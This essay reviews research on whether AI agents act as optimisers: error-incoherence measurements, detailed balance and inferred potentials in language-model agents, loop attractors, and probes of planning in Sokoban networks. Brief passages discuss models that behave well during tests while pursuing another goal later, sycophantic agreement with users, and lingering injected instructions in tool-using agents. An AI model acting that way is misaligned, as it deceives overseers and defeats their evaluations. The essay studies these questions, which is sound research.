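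Questions that need more reasoning are usually harder, so one reader objected that the result is trivial because people and machines make more mistakes on hard tasks. But making more mistakes does not necessarily raise the share of error due to variance. If the model in the third row of the table got worse and chose all four options equally often, its incoherence would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

To control for difficulty, the team compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer ones were much more incoherent but about as accurate. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a question with several plausible-seeming answers may lead a model to reason for longer and also to reach different conclusions. When the team gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning can therefore be used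 as a warning sign of inconsistent errors, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that cutting it short would make them consistent.

The effect of model size is less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent. On the hardest group of questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

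### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

The same team also trained small networks to copy an optimiser directly. The optimiser was a program that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. Networks with between about 47,000 and 5 million weights learned to predict the program's next step from 20,000 of its runs. The researchers then started each network at 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps by itself.

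Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell faster than their variance, so their remaining error was more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

The networks always chose their most likely output, so this variance came entirely from the different starting points, not from chance. A perfect optimiser would have reached the same lowest point from all of them, so in this experiment variance is a failure to optimise.

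In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM (2026) criticises the paper for relying on the ordinary meaning of "incoherence" when its technical measure is something else. RobertM also argues that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is not evidence of how an agent with the wrong goal would behave. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that patterns in the errors of toy systems often hold in much larger models, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. That is a reason to run the experiment at larger scales, but these networks learned by copying correct steps, whereas agents that learn from reward could pick up the wrong goal.

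### Can an optimiser be inconsistent?

A system whose answers vary can still be an optimiser if the problem has more than one best solution. Flint's square-root program, for example, minimises a function that has equally low minima at about 1.414 and −1.414. Suppose the program starts equally often on each side of zero and always finds the nearer minimum. Its average answer is 0. If an observer counts only the positive root as correct, bias² and variance are both 2, so the incoherence is 0.5. The program makes no error if the observer instead scores each answer by how low the function's value is.

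A reader of RobertM's essay objected that the measure would classify a perfect player as highly incoherent in games where the best strategy is to act unpredictably. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chose the same move would be easy to beat. The objection is correct if the target is a particular move, but a perfect player meets the target if it is the best achievable long-run score.

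Most of the tasks Hägele and colleagues used avoid this problem. Each multiple-choice question had one correct answer. For software repairs, they recorded which tests a program passed, so two different programs that passed every test both counted as free of error. The problem is more serious for their open-ended safety questions, where they had no correct answer to compare against and measured only how much the text varied. Two equally good replies with different content would add to that variance.

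Bias also depends on the target the observer chooses. Suppose a model always agrees with the user, and users suggest each of the four options equally often. The model has an error of 1.5 when measured against the correct answer, half of it variance, but no error when measured against the goal of agreeing with the user. Its answers look inconsistent only because the observer tested the wrong goal. A high incoherence score is therefore evidence against steady pursuit of one fixed wrong answer, but not against steady pursuit of a goal that requires different answers in different circumstances.

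RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein disagree about a related case, a model that deliberately behaves well during tests and pursues another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein classifies this as bias, because the model consistently brings about an outcome nobody intended. RobertM, replying to a similar argument, says such a model would look friendly but incoherent while anyone was measuring it. Both can be right, because tests would reveal the bias only if they included situations in which the model acted on its other goal. Arghal and colleagues, whose grid experiments also examined the network's internals, warn that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems become more capable.

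A low incoherence score does not show that something is an optimiser. RobertM points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure, and Sohl-Dickstein agrees. RobertM also asks whether a model with a tiny bias and a larger, but still small, variance should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein thinks it should, because any unintended goal would at least change from one attempt to the next.

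Another reader defended the link between variance and goals, arguing that inconsistent failures are some evidence against competent pursuit of a wrong goal. A highly capable agent with the wrong goal would normally know the best way to pursue it, so its failures should resemble one another, as they did when the CoinRun agent kept running past the coin. An agent that picked a new goal at random each time would have to remember it for the whole task, or its behaviour would become aimless. The argument works best when the observer can identify the wrong goal and predict the failures it would produce.

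One of the paper's authors accepted in the discussion that "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. Hägele and colleagues used "incoherence" in the abstract they submitted to a 2026 conference and "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that even the narrower measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

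### Dynamical systems and optimisers

The experiments do not test the paper's claim that language models before reinforcement learning are dynamical systems rather than optimisers. The main models in the experiments had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the small networks learned to copy an optimiser.

The claim also needs careful wording, because a system can be both a dynamical system and an optimiser. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, which includes the square-root program. Hägele and colleagues state the claim more exactly, saying that among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimise a fixed quantity have "measure zero", which means that a system picked at random would have zero probability of being one.

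RobertM posted a reply that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at his request. It argues that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero among all possible systems, yet language models produce it because training does not pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says this is his point, since developers have to work hard for almost every useful property. But developers do work hard to make agents that complete long tasks, so the rarity of optimisers among all possible systems is weak evidence of how often training produces one.

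## Landscape and gradient descriptions of agents

Some researchers picture a language-model agent as moving downhill on a landscape whose height is the quantity the agent optimises. Whether the picture is accurate depends on what the height represents, which can be the training loss, the quality of possible solutions to a task, or a number that an observer works out from the agent's moves. An agent can move downhill on one of these landscapes while staying still on another.

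### What the height stands for

In the *training-loss landscape*, each point is a setting of all the network's weights, and its height is the loss at that setting. Training moves the network downhill, but a trained agent looking for a formula to fit a set of measurements stays at one point, however long it works.

In the *task landscape*, each point is a candidate formula, and its height is how badly the formula fits the measurements. The agent does not necessarily move downhill on it. The shape also depends on which formulas count as neighbours. If a step can change only one symbol, a mediocre formula may have no better neighbour, and an agent that accepts only improvements would get stuck there. If a step can replace the whole formula, every formula except the best has a better neighbour.

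In the third landscape, each point is again a formula, but its height is an *inferred potential*, which the observer works out from what the agent does. If the agent often replaces formula f with formula g and rarely does the reverse, f lies higher than g. The observer doesn't need to know how well either formula fits.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each direction, so it exists only where a quantity changes smoothly. A network's weights can change by tiny amounts, but no series of tiny steps leads from one word to another. "The agent follows a gradient" therefore usually means, loosely, that the agent tends to move to states with lower values. Some researchers argue that networks carry out something like gradient descent internally when they learn from examples in a prompt, but that is a claim about mechanism, and it cannot be settled by fitting a landscape to the outputs.

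### The fitness landscape in biology

Biologists have argued about landscapes for much longer. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured combinations of genes as places on a map, where greater height means greater reproductive success. Natural selection pushes a population uphill, so the population can get stuck on a low peak even when a higher one is nearby.

The historian William Provine pointed out in 1986 that Sewall Wright had used two incompatible versions of the fitness landscape. In one, each point is an individual's combination of genes, so a population is a cloud of points. In the other, each point gives the frequency of each gene in a whole population, and its height is the population's average fitness. Someone who says that an AI agent "descends a landscape" can make a similar mistake by first using "landscape" for the space of the network's weights and then for the space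 of its answers.

The picture also misleads because it has only two horizontal directions. Ronald Fisher guessed in a 1931 letter to Wright that, with n genes, only about one in 2ⁿ level points would be a peak. With 20 genes, that is about one in a million. At the others, at least one direction still leads up. Sergey Gavrilets later argued that populations may spread along connected ridges of nearly equal fitness and seldom need to cross a valley. Neural networks have millions or billions of weights, so a drawing of their training loss as hills and valleys can mislead in the same way.

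A further problem is that fitness can depend on what other individuals do. In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described an example in Californian lizards whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, blue males guard their mates well against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak matings in orange territory. Each kind spreads when the kind it beats is common, so the three kinds rise and fall in a cycle. A population that always climbed a fixed landscape could not follow this cycle, because it would have to return to its starting point at a greater height.

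### When a potential exists

The same obstacle arises when an observer infers a potential from an agent's moves. Suppose the agent's next state depends only on its current state. In the strict sense, a potential V gives every state a number such that, for any two states f and g,

V(f) − V(g) = ln [ P(f → g) / P(g → f) ],

where P(f → g) is the probability of moving from f to g in one step. Here is an agent with three states. When it makes none of these moves, it stays where it is.

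| Pair | Probability of the move | Probability of the reverse | Drop in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.4 | 0.2 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| B to C | 0.3 | 0.1 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| A to C | 0.3 | 0.05 | ln 6 = 1.79 |

The drops from A to B and from B to C add up to the drop from A to C, because ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 6. The observer can therefore put C at 0, B at 1.10 and A at 1.79 without contradiction.

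A set of states has such a potential exactly when the transition probabilities around every closed loop multiply to the same number in both directions. From A to B to C and back to A, the product is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.006. In the reverse direction, it is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006.

The loop rule is equivalent to *detailed balance*, the condition that every move between two states is, in the long run, as frequent as its reverse. In 9,000 steps, this agent will on average be at A 1,000 times, B 2,000 times and C 6,000 times. It will move from A to B about 400 times and from B to A about 400 times. The other two pairs also balance, with about 600 and 300 moves in each direction.

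These visits give the potential directly. The frequencies are 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9, and their negative logarithms are 2.20, 1.50 and 0.41. The differences are again 0.69 and 1.10. Under detailed balance, a state's potential is the negative logarithm of its long-run visit frequency, up to an additive constant. An observer who says that the agent keeps returning to C because C has a low potential may therefore only be restating that the agent is often at C.

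Once the agent has settled, it goes uphill exactly as often as downhill. It spends most of its time at C because it seldom leaves. It trends downhill only while it is settling, for example after starting at A.

If the probability of going from C to A rises from 0.05 to 0.3, the product of the transition probabilities becomes 0.036 in one direction round the loop and stays at 0.006 in the other, so no exact potential exists. Comparing A and C directly puts them at the same height, but comparing them through B puts A higher by ln 6. The agent now circulates from A to B to C and back to A. In 6,300 steps it goes from A to B about 680 times and from B to A only about 380 times, with the same surplus of 300 from B to C and from C to A. An observer can still use minus the logarithms of the visiting frequencies as heights, but these no longer predict the moves. They put A above B by 0.11, while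 the ratio of the probabilities of moving between A and B requires a difference of 0.69.

Detailed balance is a poor test of whether something is an optimiser. A robot that patrols three rooms in order violates it but may be doing its job perfectly. Flint's square-root program also violates it, because the program goes from 1 to 1.4 and never from 1.4 to 1, even though the function it minimises decreases with every step. For such a program, "potential" can only mean a quantity that decreases as the system runs, which is a weaker sense of the word.

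### Moves between words and formulas

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, looked for strict potentials in language-model agents. One agent received a word whose letters add up to 100, such as ATTITUDE, counting A as 1, B as 2 and so on up to 26 for Z. It had to reply with another such word, which became the next prompt. It saw only the current word, so its reply could not depend on earlier ones.

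The team collected about 20,000 replies from each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 distinct valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 nano produced 645. In a separate test, they started Claude and Gemini from 100 strings, including nonsense such as ZZXX, and let each run for ten steps. Claude reached ATTITUDE from 89 of the strings and Gemini from 99.

To find a potential, the team borrowed the principle of least action from physics. They chose the heights that make this sum as small as possible:

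S = Σ P(f → g) × exp( −[V(f) − V(g)] / 2 ).

The sum runs over all pairs of states. A probable move adds little if it goes down and a lot if it goes up, so the smallest sum puts the starting points of probable moves above their destinations. If the agent had only the states A and B from the table, the sum would depend on the drop d between them:

0.4 × exp(−d/2) + 0.2 × exp(d/2).

This is smallest when d is ln 2, the correct drop. With more states, the fit still recovers the strict potential whenever one exists.

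In Claude's data, PERSONAL led to ATTITUDE all 3,500 times. ATTITUDE led to PERSONAL only 31 times out of 3,542. In most of the other cases, the model repeated ATTITUDE or gave an invalid answer. PERSONAL therefore lies above ATTITUDE by ln(3,542/31), or 4.7.

The other agent searched for formulas to fit a set of measurements. A program showed a language model an earlier formula and a description of the data, and the model proposed new formulas. The team used ten model generators and set the program to choose the earlier formula almost at random, so the search's direction came mainly from the models rather than from selecting good formulas. They recorded 50,228 transitions between 7,484 distinct formulas.

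They then compared the drops in the fitted potential with the logarithms of the measured ratios, for pairs of formulas where the agent had moved both ways. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. They also checked loops of three states without using the fitted potential. In 140 triplets of words and 620 triplets of formulas, the products in the two directions agreed within the margin of error.

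The result could have come out differently. As a control, the team built an agent whose states were strings of random integers. The model predicted the next integer, and a program used the prediction as the seed for a new random string. This agent did not satisfy detailed balance. For each task, the researchers also computed the correlation they would get if the agent left each state as often as before but went to random destinations, and the correlation for a simulated agent that obeys detailed balance, given the same amount of data:

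| Task | Pairs compared | Measured correlation | With random destinations | With simulated detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words beginning with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words adding up to a multiple of 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
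| Random strings (GPT-5 nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Meaningful states come closer to detailed balance than random strings do, though the five-letter words are only slightly closer and two tasks have very few pairs. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Song and colleagues claimed the first discovery of a macroscopic physical law in how language models generate text. The wording in the revised abstract, "evidence consistent with a tendency toward detailed balance", matches the table better.

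### How far the data support a potential

A potential that fitted would be a real pattern by Dennett's standard. The 645 words form 207,690 pairs, each with its own ratio of probabilities, and detailed balance would derive all of these ratios from just 645 values of the potential, one per word.

The fitting procedure, however, returns a best set of heights whether or not an exact potential exists. Applied to the altered three-state agent, which circulates, it puts A at 0.48, B at 0.29 and C at 0. These heights imply that the agent is 1.2 times as likely to go from A to B as from B to A, when the true ratio is 2. For B and C they imply 1.3 instead of 3, and for A and C they imply 1.6 instead of 1. The circulation can't be seen in the ordering of A, B and C. A picture of states arranged by fitted potential is therefore not evidence that a potential exists, and the evidence has to come from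 how well the ratios and loops agree.

Claude's word data cannot be used to test the loops, because the only pairs with moves in both directions link ATTITUDE to PERSONAL, PROBLEM and DISCIPLINE, and these three links form no closed loop. Exact potentials for these four words therefore exist whatever the probabilities are. BUZZY led to other words but no word led to it, which gives it an infinitely high potential. The data do show that Claude is strongly drawn to one word, but this is equally compatible with a model that has no tendency towards detailed balance.

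The 620 triplets of formulas are more informative, though some are weak evidence. The team required at least two observations of each move, and the estimated probability of a move seen only twice is very uncertain. If all six moves in a triplet were that rare, the ratio between the two products would have a typical error of more than a factor of five. A loop as lopsided as the altered example, where the products differ by a factor of six, could easily appear balanced. Triplets with more observations test the condition more precisely.

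Most moves play no part in the correlation of 0.92. The agent made 21,697 distinct moves between formulas, and the 1,317 pairs account for about 12% of them. For most of the rest, the team saw the move in one direction only, often just once. They checked whether the missing reverse moves were rare enough to be compatible with the fitted heights, and most were. That check is reasonable, but violations could still go undetected where data are missing.

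When Song and colleagues kept only formulas that the agent had left at least 50 times, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.82, and the mismatch became slightly larger than sampling error alone would produce. They attribute this to small differences between the overall fit and the best-sampled formulas. For GPT-5 nano's words, they report systematic deviations from detailed balance at high potentials.

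They fitted the heights to all the transitions and calculated the correlation using pairs from those same transitions. The comparison with random destinations shows that fitting alone would not produce a correlation of 0.92, but it doesn't show how well the heights would predict moves left out of the fit. Researchers could test this by fitting the potential to half the transitions and predicting the ratios in the other half. A harder test would be to leave out all direct moves between two states, predict their ratio from the route through a third, and then measure it. In the first three-state example, someone who knew only the ratios for A and B and for B and C could correctly predict a ratio of 6 for A and C.

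### Potentials and rules

Song and colleagues infer from their results that language models may work "by implicitly learning a class of underlying potential functions" instead of by learning sets of rules and strategies. This inference assumes that rules would not produce detailed balance, but very simple rules can produce it.

Suppose a model ignores the current word and always draws its reply from the same list, choosing ATTITUDE with probability 0.6, DISCIPLINE with 0.3 and PERSONAL with 0.1. It moves from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE with probability 0.6 and back with probability 0.1, so PERSONAL lies ln 6 higher in the landscape. The transition probabilities around the loop of three words multiply to 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 in either direction. Any such list with fixed probabilities satisfies detailed balance exactly, and still does if the observer discards replies that repeat the prompt, as the team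 did. Yet the model makes no comparisons and isn't moving towards a goal, because it only draws some words more often than others.

Claude's data look rather like this, since all its valid replies to TURKEY, PERSONAL, PROBLEM and DISCIPLINE were ATTITUDE. The model has very probably read an old motivational saying about words whose letters add up to 100, and ATTITUDE is its punchline, which would explain the preference. The prompt still had some effect, because BUZZY led to TURKEY 1,254 times and no other word led to TURKEY. The random-destination control does not test whether the agent's favourites explain the data, because it sends the agent to every state equally often and so removes the favourites along with any influence of the current state. A better control would keep the favourites and remove only the influence of the current state.

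An agent with no preference between states can also be described by a potential. Suppose words are linked in a network, and the agent always moves to a neighbour chosen uniformly at random. This rule always satisfies detailed balance. If one word has ten neighbours, and one of those neighbours has no other link, the agent always moves from the single-link word to the ten-link word and makes the reverse move one time in ten. The single-link word's potential is therefore higher by ln 10. The ten-link word has a lower potential only because it has more neighbours.

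Some programs do contain a potential and use it. In the Metropolis algorithm, which physicists have used since 1953, a program proposes a random change and computes the difference in height. It always accepts a step down, and accepts a step up with a probability that shrinks as the increase in height grows. The algorithm too satisfies detailed balance if it is as likely to propose a change as its reverse. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell from detailed balance alone whether the system computed heights, drew from a list or wandered between neighbours. The Metropolis algorithm is itself a set of rules, so a system can follow rules and use a potential at the same time.

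Critics call a language model a "stochastic parrot" if they think it merely repeats patterns in its training text according to their frequency. HackerNoon's *The "Stochastic Parrot" Narrative Is Dead. Physics Killed It* drew a bolder conclusion from the study, arguing that a system which satisfies detailed balance "calculates gradients" towards correct answers, while a parrot would not. This is wrong because, as the list of favourites shows, a parrot that repeated words purely by frequency would satisfy detailed balance exactly.

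The study is more cautious about mechanism. According to its supplement, standard language models define no energy for their outputs, so any such quantity must be reconstructed afterwards, as the study's potential was. *Energy-based transformers*, by contrast, compute an energy for each candidate prediction and improve the prediction by gradient descent while they run, so they literally move downhill in energy. But the supplement adds that even these networks need not satisfy detailed balance when described at the level of whole words or formulas. A model could therefore have an internal energy without an inferred potential, or the reverse.

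The team also used an automated search with 16 language models to find an explicit equation for the potential in the formula-fitting task. After 4,000 rounds, the search produced an equation with 49 adjustable parameters. It assigns each formula a potential based on features such as its complexity, the functions it uses and whether its syntax is complete. Of the agent's frequent moves, 69.56% lowered this potential.

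This is a stronger kind of result than a separate height for every formula, since 49 numbers cannot store thousands of heights. It is also a weaker match, because it covers only the direction of each move, which a coin toss would get right half the time, and not the move's probability. The search selected this potential for its fit to the agent's transitions, so its success there does not show how well it would fit another data set. It also does not show that 49 numbers are needed, since the far shorter description "the model tends to simplify" might predict the direction of many of the same moves.

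### Low potential and good solutions

Even an accurate potential may not measure success at the task. In the word task, all valid words are equally good answers, so the task landscape is flat among them. Claude nevertheless prefers ATTITUDE, and its inferred potential drops by 4.7 between two of the valid words.

In the formula task, Song and colleagues plotted the potential of each formula against its error. When the agent started from a poor formula, the models' own tendencies helped it find a better one. After it had reached a good fit, those tendencies no longer led towards better formulas, and an agent that kept following its potential could move to a worse one. The researchers therefore recommend strengthening the models' tendencies early in a search and weakening them later so that the agent explores more freely.

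The steepness of an agent's landscape depends partly on the software around the model, so developers can increase it without changing the weights. Suppose a program asks the model for several replies and accepts one only if at least n of them agree. When the probabilities are small, this raises the ratio of a move's probability to that of its reverse to roughly the nth power. If n is 3, a move that was twice as likely as its reverse becomes about eight times as likely, and every drop in height becomes about three times as large.

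### Loops that settle and loops that wander

The prompt can change the landscape even more. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly gave a model its own last output, with the same instruction each time. The outputs settled into a group with similar meanings when the instruction was to paraphrase the text, but kept shifting in meaning and formed no stable group when it was to negate the text. Because the model was the same, Tacheny concludes that the instruction determines whether a loop converges.

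To measure this, Tacheny used an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and adjusted the similarity scores to agree with human judgements. A run of outputs counts as a cluster if neighbouring outputs are similar enough and none lies too far from the average. The "attractor" is the centre of the cluster. A loop that stays in one cluster is contractive, one that alternates between several is oscillatory, and one that never settles is exploratory. Tacheny thought loops might oscillate but saw none that did.

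This is a much weaker sense of "attractor" than Flint's target set, which a system reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. A program that copied its input unchanged would have an attractor by Tacheny's definition wherever it started, because all its outputs would be identical, even though copying neither brings different texts together nor undoes changes to them. Paraphrasing is partly like copying, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original. An experimenter could test whether a paraphrase loop has attractors in the stronger sense by starting it from texts with different meanings to see whether they come together, or by changing the meaning halfway through to see whether the loop undoes the change. The 100 starting strings in the word task were a test of the first kind.

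Tacheny's result also bears on the suggestion by Song and colleagues that the potentials may be independent of the model and the prompt. If changing the instruction turns a loop that settles into one that wanders, no single landscape can describe the model under both instructions. The word task shows that the model matters too. With the same kind of prompt, Claude kept to 5 words and GPT-5 nano ranged over 645. Different agents might still share detailed balance, but this implies only that each has some potential, and the heights of that potential can differ between agents.

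In some studies, the experimenter adds the landscape. In *Semantic Lenia*, Kayama (2026) adds a term to a model's scores for possible next words as it writes. The term pulls the text towards a chosen concept when the text is fairly near and pushes it away when it gets too close. Kayama calls the similarity to the concept a potential and describes the resulting text as orbiting an attractor. The potential has a causal role here, because a program computes it and acts on it at every step. But the experiment shows only how the model responds to the added term, not where its text would go without it.

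A claim that an agent has an attractor needs a measurable condition behind it. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, states one while discussing why some unwanted instructions keep affecting an agent long after they enter it. Let V be the squared distance between the agent's present state and a supposed resting point. The agent would be drawn there if, at each step, the expected change in V were less than

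−αV + β,

where α is the strength of the pull and β the amount of random disturbance. With some further conditions, the agent would end up within a distance of about √(β/α). If α were 0.5 and β 0.02, that distance would be 0.2.

Wang calls this account a heuristic interpretation, "not a theorem". Nobody has access to a deployed agent's full state or transition probabilities, so Wang could not check the condition. Some of the unwanted influences in the experiments also faded over time, which would not happen if there were a universal pull towards them. To test the condition, a researcher would have to define the state and the resting point before looking at the data, then measure whether the distance between them shrinks on average from many starting points.

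Defining the state is the hardest part for agents that do ordinary work. The word agent saw one word at a time, and the paraphrase loop one text at a time, so both could return to an earlier state. An agent that repairs software usually keeps a growing record of its commands and their results. If its state is the whole record, it never returns to the same state, so no move has a reverse and detailed balance cannot hold. A researcher could describe the agent more coarsely, for example by the current contents of the files, which can recur. But the next move may then depend on something the description leaves out. An agent that has already tried a change and seen it fail will probably do something different when it returns to the same files, and a landscape that gives those files a single height cannot represent that difference.

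## Evidence of planning inside game-playing networks

A landscape fitted to an agent's moves does not show how the agent chooses them, so to find out whether a network plans, researchers have to examine what it computes between input and output. They have got furthest with networks that solve puzzles and play board games, because the rules and the goal are known and a plan has an obvious form, a list of future moves.

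### Reading a plan and changing it

A network's activations at any moment are a long list of numbers. A linear probe scores each possible answer, such as "this box will go up", by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding the results. Researchers record activations while the network plays, note what it does later, and adjust the probe's weights until the right answer usually gets the highest score. If the probe also works on new games, the activations contain information about future moves.

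The probe might still be calculating the answer itself from a copy of the board in the activations. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on the board alone, or on a network with random weights. Even a probe that beats these controls may read something that the network does not use to choose moves. For example, a network might push boxes by a fixed rule and compute the distance from box to target for some other purpose. A probe could use that distance to predict when the box will arrive, although the rule that picks the moves does not use it.

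An intervention can test whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. The experimenter changes the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then checks whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Suppose two activations are (1, 3) and the probe's weights for "up" are (2, 1), so "up" scores 5. The smallest change that raises the score to 15 is to add the weights twice, which gives (5, 5). If the network now pushes the box up, the information probably helped to cause its choice. A large change could also affect behaviour by disrupting the network, so a careful experimenter compares its effect with that of a change of the same size in a random direction.

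Two other interventions need no probe. *Ablation* sets an activation or connection to zero, and *patching* replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input, as Arghal and colleagues did with the grid agent.

### A network that solves Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

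In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network on levels with four boxes. They gave it no planning procedure and no program for predicting the effects of moves. The network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and it carries its activations over from one move to the next.

The experimenters judged planning by behaviour, testing for three properties that a planner should have. First, a planner should cope with new situations. The network solved 99% of levels it had not seen, and its performance dropped by only 3.5% when they raised the number of boxes to seven. Second, a planner should learn from fairly few examples. The network still did well on new levels after training on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000. Third, a planner should benefit from time to think. When the experimenters made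 the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

The network's improvement with extra thinking time suggests that it plans, but extra time would help any slow calculation. For example, the network might need several steps just to spread information about distant walls across the board.

### Plans fifty steps ahead

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design, with 1.29 million weights, and probed its internals. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square. The probe predicted at least 90% of these pushes correctly 50 steps before they happened.

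The researchers then altered the internal representations that each probe had read. The prediction score in the table, F1, is out of 100 and falls if a probe gives false positives or misses real cases.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
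| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The box the agent would push next was fairly easy to read from the network, but changing that information hardly ever changed what the agent did. Changing the box directions had a much larger effect, and many of the failures involved a push that would have made the level unsolvable. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate for box directions rose to 82.5%. By the same generous standard, the rate for the agent's own direction was only 20.7%.

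The probe also showed that the plan became longer and more accurate with each step of thinking time. In levels that the network could solve only with extra thinking time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it.

The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. These circles would count as mistakes in a test that compared its moves with the best ones. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this "pacing" gives the network time to compute. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. The plan's accuracy rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at the same stage of other games. When they retrained the network with a "do nothing" move that lost less reward than walking, it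 replaced much of the walking with that move.

A probe for detecting whether the agent was pacing did poorly, so the network may not represent pacing. Training could have strengthened the habit simply because agents that paced solved more levels.

### Making the agent follow a different plan

At about the same time, Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They count a system as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

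To test the last requirement, the experimenters built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they made these changes in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. The same test on a box's route succeeded in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random changes.

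The success with the agent's own route is compatible with the 7.1% in the table because the levels differed. Here the agent had a long walk before it reached any boxes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that information about the agent's route matters only when it is not pushing a box, so an intervention on that information can fail if the experimenter tries it while the agent is pushing one.

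The evidence that the network evaluates plans is less direct. Bush and colleagues read the plan after every pass through the layers and saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at once. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared first, then a longer route that worked replaced it. They call this parallel bidirectional search. But they chose these examples to illustrate a pattern, and the network could drop a route without comparing it with another.

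### How the network extends a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) showed what makes the routes grow. The network's activations form 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board, and the team found that 59 of them hold parts of the plan. A high number on one square of a "down" channel means a box on that square will move down. When the team erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

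Suppose a box stands on open floor and its target is two squares down and two to the right. The box could go down first or right first, and both routes take four pushes. The network settles on a route roughly as follows:

1. *Start.* Small filters detect the box and the target, and activate the "down" and "right" channels beside them.
2. *Extend.* Further filters copy activity to the next square in the direction of the push. Matching filters work backwards from the target.
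3. *Turn.* Weaker filters copy activity from one direction's channel to another's, so that a route can go round a corner.
4. *Stop.* Walls and targets produce negative values, which cancel any extension beyond them.
5. *Choose.* "Down" and "right" are now both active on the box's square. Each strengthens itself and suppresses the other until one remains.
6. *Act.* Other channels copy the route one square behind the box, where the agent must stand to push, and pick out its next move.

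A simplified calculation shows how the fifth step turns a small lead into a clear choice. Suppose "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.48, and each update adds half of a channel's own value and subtracts half of the other's. The gap doubles with each update, so after five updates the values are 0.81 and 0.17. In a level with two equally good routes, the real network chose "down" because that channel happened to reinforce itself more strongly. When the team cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

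The same filters let the network abandon a bad route. In a larger level, a route growing backwards from the target ran into a wall. The negative value there spread back along the route and weakened it, and a different branch grew from an earlier junction. When the experimenters forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

### Whether this counts as search

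The internal-search definition requires a system to generate, score and select plans. The Sokoban network generates alternatives, since both routes appear together, and suppression between channels selects one.

The scoring is harder to identify. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a channel's activity to an estimate of how good a move would be, because targets raise the activity and obstacles lower it. But the training reward penalised every step, so such an estimate should be lower for longer routes, and activity does not fall with route length. They tested this by starting the network with two unfinished routes in its activations, one of 13 squares and the other of 7. When both had two squares left, the network chose the longer route, whose activity reached the target more strongly along a straight line. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had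 two, it chose the shorter.

The network therefore selects the route that connects first, or the one that connects more strongly if two connect at the same time. This is usually the shorter route, although the network doesn't measure the length of either.

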